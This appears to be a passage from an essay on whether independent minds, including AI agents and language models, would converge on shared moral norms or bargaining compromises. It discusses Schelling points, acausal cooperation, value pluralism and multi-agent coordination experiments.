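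Critch thinks his argument leads to what is arguably a limited moral realism, though he doesn't assume realism at the start. For a fixed population, the cosmic question has the same correct answer whoever asks it, and no single being can change that answer. But the answer depends on what minds in general would say, so it isn't stance-independent.

Such an answer also requires only a bare majority. The beings must choose between two words, so there will be an answer unless they split exactly in half. If 50.1 percent say "good", then "good" is the cosmic Schelling answer, so we can't tell from the existence of an answer whether the beings nearly all agree or are almost evenly split.

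One reader asked why anyone should act on these answers. He suspected that the cosmic Schelling answer to whether you should follow it or your own morality would be to follow your own morality. Critch thought it sounded reasonable to act on your own considered morality, and asked only that you include the cosmic answers in what you consider. He said that an agent with almost any goal can benefit from being easy to cooperate with and from avoiding conflict. These reasons are goal-relative, and they are weaker for an agent so powerful that it doesn't need partners.

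### Outsiders, conquerors and obedient machines

Many human groups have condemned stealing among themselves while praising raids on their neighbours. Critch thinks they already accept the norm against stealing but apply it too narrowly. A reader objected that the raiders would find it unnatural to ask a single question about whether stealing is good or bad. They would want to split it into two, and might then agree that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good.

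Critch replied that two groups also belong to a larger system, which can flourish through trade or perish through conflict, so stealing between groups is stealing at the next scale up. He conceded that the cosmic answer to "Is it better to steal from insiders or outsiders?" might be "outsiders". The reader pointed out that scales differ, since laws are harder to enforce between nations than between neighbours.

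Critch says that invading another civilisation would be Schelling-bad because civilisations can form larger communities with norms of their own. That is plausible when they are similar in strength and will keep dealing with each other. But if one of them can take over all its neighbours, there may never be a larger community that benefits from its restraint, which is a serious difficulty for the argument.

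The answer also depends on which beings we count. The same reader thought that if we weighted beings by the resources they control, Critch was giving too little weight to bacteria and to single minds that have consumed their home planets. Critch suggests letting the beings help choose. We would start with any mixture that seems general to us, ask each being in it what mixture seems general to it, average the replies, and repeat the process with the new mixture. He thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would win at each stage.

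This process might not produce a fair compromise, because beings who care about nobody else could come to dominate the population. Suppose a population is half X and half Y. Each X gives 80 percent of the weight to X and 20 percent to Y, while each Y gives all of it to Y. X's share of the population falls from 50 percent to 40, then to 32, and eventually to almost nothing. If each X gave only 1 percent to Y, X's share would still fall to almost nothing, but more slowly.

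When a reader raised a similar worry, Critch answered that civilisations survive and grow better when their members recognise that others exist and do useful things. This is a reason to expect few self-absorbed beings at the start. But in the example even a few would eventually dominate, so the method needs another rule about whose opinion of the population counts.

Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that other civilisations would have much use for the idea of stealing. When he writes software with AI agents, he often stops one that has gone wrong and reclaims its resources, and the agents do the same to their own helpers. He suggested that a civilisation of agents that all serve one central intelligence might think taking resources without permission is good, because asking wastes time, or might never consider the matter. He thought "stealing is bad" was an obvious rule for humans because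 our values differ from person to person and we can't easily put what we take to full use.

Critch replied that he had started by studying the boundaries that separate agents from their surroundings. He noticed that lasting agents tend to live where others respect those boundaries, and only then looked for a human word for taking things across them. He suggested that if a controller constantly redirects its helpers, it might be better to treat the whole system as one agent.

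This reply keeps the definition consistent, but it implies that Dai is partly right, because a norm about boundaries between agents matters only where there are separate agents with something to lose. Many civilisations may have such agents, and those made up of agents with different goals surely do. For them, Critch's argument gives some reason to expect a norm against upsetting each other's plans, but much less reason to expect them to agree on who owns what.

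### Compromise between strangers who never meet

Agents can't work out how much of a resource to give each other from an answer of just "good" or "bad". A more ambitious proposal is that agents who never meet could reach the same compromise by reasoning alone. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. The copies can't communicate, but they will almost certainly make the same choice, so if one cooperates, it has strong evidence that the other is cooperating too. Under some theories of rational choice, this evidence is a reason to cooperate, while under others an agent should consider only what its act causes.

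In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld applied the idea to the whole universe. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but want different things. If we give weight to their goals, that is evidence that they give weight to ours, and everyone can benefit. He suggested that all these agents should maximise the same sum of everyone's payoffs, rescaled to make them comparable.

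Treutlein illustrates the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend their units on either agent's goals. Alice's payoff is the total amount spent on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so an agent who spends *x* on them adds √(2*x*) to his payoff. Treutlein calculates the Nash solution for this example, and the table adds results for the other familiar rules.

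| Rule | Each agent spends on Bob's goals | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | Alice 0, Bob 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1.85 | 11.30 | 3.85 |
| Egalitarian | 2.05 | 10.89 | 4.05 |
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 14 | 2 |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules lead to nearly the same compromise here, so Alice and Bob could disagree about which to use and lose almost nothing. The utilitarian rule would leave Bob worse off than he would be with no compromise, so he would have no reason to join.

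Choosing different rules can do more harm. Suppose Alice follows the utilitarian rule and spends 0.5 on Bob's goals, while Bob follows the egalitarian rule and spends 2.05 on them. Alice gets 12.45, but Bob gets only about 3.0, less than he would get without any compromise. They also waste resources. If each spent 1.28 on Bob's goals, Alice would do just as well and Bob would get 3.2. Treutlein proves that, under certain conditions, agents can reach the Pareto frontier only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of payoffs.

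So the agents need to know which compromise the others will choose. Treutlein thinks Nash's solution could be their focal point. He reports that searches of academic papers found more than ten times as many about it as about Kalai and Smorodinsky's, though he admits this may be because Nash was more famous and published first. It seems possible that other civilisations would also discover a simple product before a more complicated rule. But the paper counts are evidence about what human economists study, much as the answers Schelling got about the clock at Grand Central were evidence about what Yale students would choose.

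The reasoning that supports cooperation also doesn't determine which compromise to choose. Treutlein studies dependency equilibria, in which each agent's action is the best one available given what that action suggests about the others. He shows that any outcome that makes everyone better off than they would be without cooperation can be an equilibrium of this kind. Patient owners have a similarly wide range of equilibria under the folk theorem.

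Agents might not want to include everyone. In one of Treutlein's three-agent examples, the third agent can do little to help the other two, yet Nash's solution gives it 5.67 and them 4.33 each. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Agents also have to guess who else exists. In another example, the gains from cooperation shrink roughly with the square of the probability that each kind of agent assigns to the other kind existing.

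Agents who reason almost identically might still settle on a single compromise, because they would probably choose the same rule for the same reasons. The proposal depends on that similarity, so we can't use it to predict what minds that reason very differently would choose.

### Reasons to expect lasting disagreement

*Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether there is a natural concept of goodness for minds to discover, includes the thesis that neither humans nor AI language models have found one. On this view, human morals work best in situations close to our ordinary experience and "fail massively" outside them. A mind that had really discovered what goodness is should be able to answer practical questions, such as which constitutions are strictly better than others. This test is demanding, since someone could know that torture is wrong and still fail it, but it is a fair challenge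 to anyone who expects reasoning to settle how agents with different goals should live together.

Joel Leibo and several colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, went further in a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt. They think that much work on making AI systems behave ethically relies on what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which says that rational agents who kept talking under ideal conditions would end up with a single ethics. They consider this assumption doubtful and unnecessary. In its place they propose to treat disagreement as normal and to manage it by four principles:

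1. *Contextual grounding.* What is appropriate depends on the setting. A joke that suits a comedy club may not suit a funeral.
2. *Community customisation.* Different communities should be able to have systems that follow different norms.
3. *Continual adaptation.* Norms change, so systems have to keep adjusting to them.
4. *Polycentric governance.* Several overlapping authorities should share decisions, so that no single one sets the rules for everybody.

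For the field, this would mean looking for terms that A and B can accept and revise, without expecting them ever to agree on what the field is for. This approach resembles Wong's requirement that a morality should accommodate people who disagree. But Leibo and colleagues offer it mainly as a way to avoid conflict, so it doesn't depend on a theory of moral truth.

The obvious objection is that if we judge actions only by what is appropriate in a community, we seem unable to condemn atrocities such as slavery or massacre when that community's norms permit them. Abolitionists thought that slavery was wrong where it was happening and that its defenders were mistaken, not merely that it was inappropriate by some other community's standards.

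Leibo and colleagues' approach leaves some room for resistance to slavery. The victims belong to the community too, and other communities can impose penalties or offer refuge. You can also fight slavery without believing that every ideal reasoner would join you. But if slaveholders are strong enough to keep the peace, managing conflict well might mean leaving them alone. To rule that out, the approach needs a limit that doesn't come from the communities' own norms, and people would disagree about that limit too.

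Disagreement among real people, who are often ignorant or biased, can't settle whether ideal reasoners would agree. Even someone who is sure that they would agree still has to find out what they would agree on, and people have committed atrocities while certain that they already knew.

### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

Artificial agents let researchers see what happens when agents start with different norms. In 2021 Julian Stastny and five colleagues pointed out that most experiments on cooperation between learning programs used games with one cooperative outcome that all players could accept. They studied games with several such outcomes, where the players disagreed about which was best. One was a repeated, lopsided version of the two diners' game, and in another, players moved around a grid collecting coins.

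Some of the agents followed a method similar to tit for tat. Each used a welfare function, a formula for ranking outcomes by everyone's payoffs, to work out what cooperation required. It then cooperated as long as the other player did, and punished deviations. Suppose one outcome gives the players payoffs of 4 and 1, and another gives them 2 each. An agent that maximises the total will consider the first outcome cooperative, while one whose welfare function penalises inequality will choose the second.

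Agents cooperated well when they had the same welfare function but often failed to when their welfare functions differed, even though each was willing to cooperate by its own standard. Each saw the other's idea of fair play as cheating, so they punished each other and both did worse.

Giving agents several acceptable welfare functions instead of one greatly increased cooperation. If the other player was following any of these functions, the agent could switch to it. The agents had not discovered which welfare function was correct, and they needed only some overlap between the norms they could accept.

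An agent that accepts many norms is easy to exploit, because the other player can insist on whichever norm favours itself. Accepting fewer norms makes the agent harder to exploit but more likely to end up in a fight. Even two flexible agents may have to decide which of them should give way, so flexibility reduces the bargaining problem without removing it.

### Conventions among language models

Language models, which learn from human text, can form conventions without anyone telling them which to choose. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed this in a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*. They repeatedly paired members of a group of models at random and asked each to choose a name from a fixed list. The models gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each model had access only to its own recent encounters, yet whole groups came to use the same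 name.

The groups also favoured some names over others, even when individual models had no preference. Small differences in how the models responded to successes and failures added up over many encounters. A minority that always used another name could sometimes make the rest of the group switch, and the size of the minority needed varied widely between models. These conventions didn't reflect merit, because the names were equally good, as in Lewis's simplest examples, and no model had anything to lose from a switch.

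Coordination is harder when interests conflict. In a 2025 study, Elif Akata, Eric Schulz and colleagues had language models play many kinds of repeated games. GPT-4, a model from 2023, did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where it could protect itself, but badly in the two diners' game. When its partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its own favourite. It could predict the partner's next move if asked, but didn't use the prediction. When the researchers told it to predict the move before choosing, it began to take turns. Newer models may not have this weakness, since better reasoning could lead them to predict the move and use the prediction without being told.

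Taking turns suits a repeated game in which both players gain about equally from their favourite outcomes. If the gains are unequal, the players still have to decide whether to equalise turns or payoffs, and they can't work out which is right by predicting each other's moves.

Even if every current model chose the same division, that would be weak evidence that independent minds would do so. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of human writing, which include discussions of equal shares, Nash's solution and the Eiffel Tower, and then on human judgements about which answers are helpful or fair. Agreement between models would therefore reflect their shared training more than independent reasoning.

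Asking the same question in a different language can change a model's answer. The reader who thought of Notre-Dame put the Paris question to Google's Gemini model in both English and French. It suggested the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in front of Notre-Dame in French. This was one person's informal test, but it is what you would expect if the model's answer depended on what seems obvious to people who write in the language of the question.

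Disagreement between such models could be more informative than agreement. If models trained on the same books still can't settle on one division, we should be less confident that agents with nothing in common would. Stastny and colleagues' agents hadn't learned from human writing, but people had chosen their welfare functions, so those agents weren't independent of human ideas either. A stronger test would train agents in very different environments, without human text or a built-in norm of fairness, and then require them to share something with each other.
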